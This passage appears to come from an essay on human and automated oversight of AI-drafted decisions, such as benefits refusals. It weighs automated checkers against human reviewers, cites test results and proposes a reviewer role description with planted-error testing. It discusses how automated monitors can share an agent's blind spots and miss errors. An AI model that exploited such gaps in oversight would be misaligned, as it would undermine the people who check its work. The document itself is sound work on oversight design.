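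An automated check doesn't get tired, and it can leave people more attention for important decisions. But Yan's participants didn't become stricter when they had fewer prompts, so an employer can't assume people will use that attention well.

The main objection is that an automated check removes a person's judgement about what she wants. A model can detect that nobody asked for travel insurance, but only the traveller knows whether she would like it. Similarly, a check built on the agency's rules would find nothing wrong with the refusal letter to the benefits claimant whose form arrived late because he was in hospital, whereas an officer could ask her manager for an exception.

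Employers also have to rely heavily on the developer's own tests, such as Anthropic's. Yan tested an Anthropic model independently of the company, but that evidence covers only one set of decisions made in advance. Yan's result of seven out of seven is compatible with a long-run rate as low as 59%. In a separate test, Yan used the same model to sort software tools by their consequences. A rule against a category of action would have missed 14% of the tools it should have stopped, and the model gave five of the ten difficult tools different action labels on repeated runs.

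An agent and its automated checker may also share blind spots if they use similar models. The eight GPT-4o set-ups apparently did, since they agreed on labels that the human coders rejected. A human reviewer misses many errors too, but probably not always the same ones as the models.

The case for automated checks seems stronger for frequent actions that are easy to undo, because a person who clicks "yes" all day adds little protection. It is much weaker for decisions that are hard to reverse or depend on someone's values, such as refusing housing support. An employer could compare its reviewers with the automated check by giving both the same mix of correct items and planted errors. Removing the person may also make a decision solely automated under data protection law.

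### A proposed role description

Yorke proposes a short record of what an AI system is for, which version and settings the organisation tested, how it performed, which outputs go to reviewers, and who must act on problems. The developer and the employer could extend this into a written description of the reviewer's role. The proposal below is for the benefits officer, and the evidence above supports some parts better than others. The agency should ask its officers about the terms before it agrees to them.

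- **Meaning of approval:** "Approve" means that the officer has compared the income figure with every payslip and read the reasons for the decision. The description lists anything she isn't expected to verify.
- **Evidence:** The developer shows the source documents beside the draft and says where the system tends to fail, for instance on foreign pensions.
- **Time:** The two organisations measure how long experienced officers need for a proper check. The agency sets a daily limit from that figure, and unfinished drafts wait.
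- **Refusal:** The agency states how much doubt justifies a refusal. A refusal needs one line of explanation, counts as completed work and goes to a named colleague.
- **Routing:** The description gives the rule for choosing which drafts get a full check, including a random sample of those that seem safe. The developer warns the agency before changing any setting that affects the rule.
- **Testing:** The agency plants errors on an announced schedule and shares the team's results with the developer. If the catch rate falls below an agreed level, the agency reduces the queue or suspends the system.
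- **Responsibility:** The officer answers for the checks she had the time and evidence to make. The agency answers for the workload, and the developer for faults in the product and its instructions.
- **Changes:** After a major update to the AI system, the agency repeats the planted-error test and the two organisations revise the time limits if necessary.
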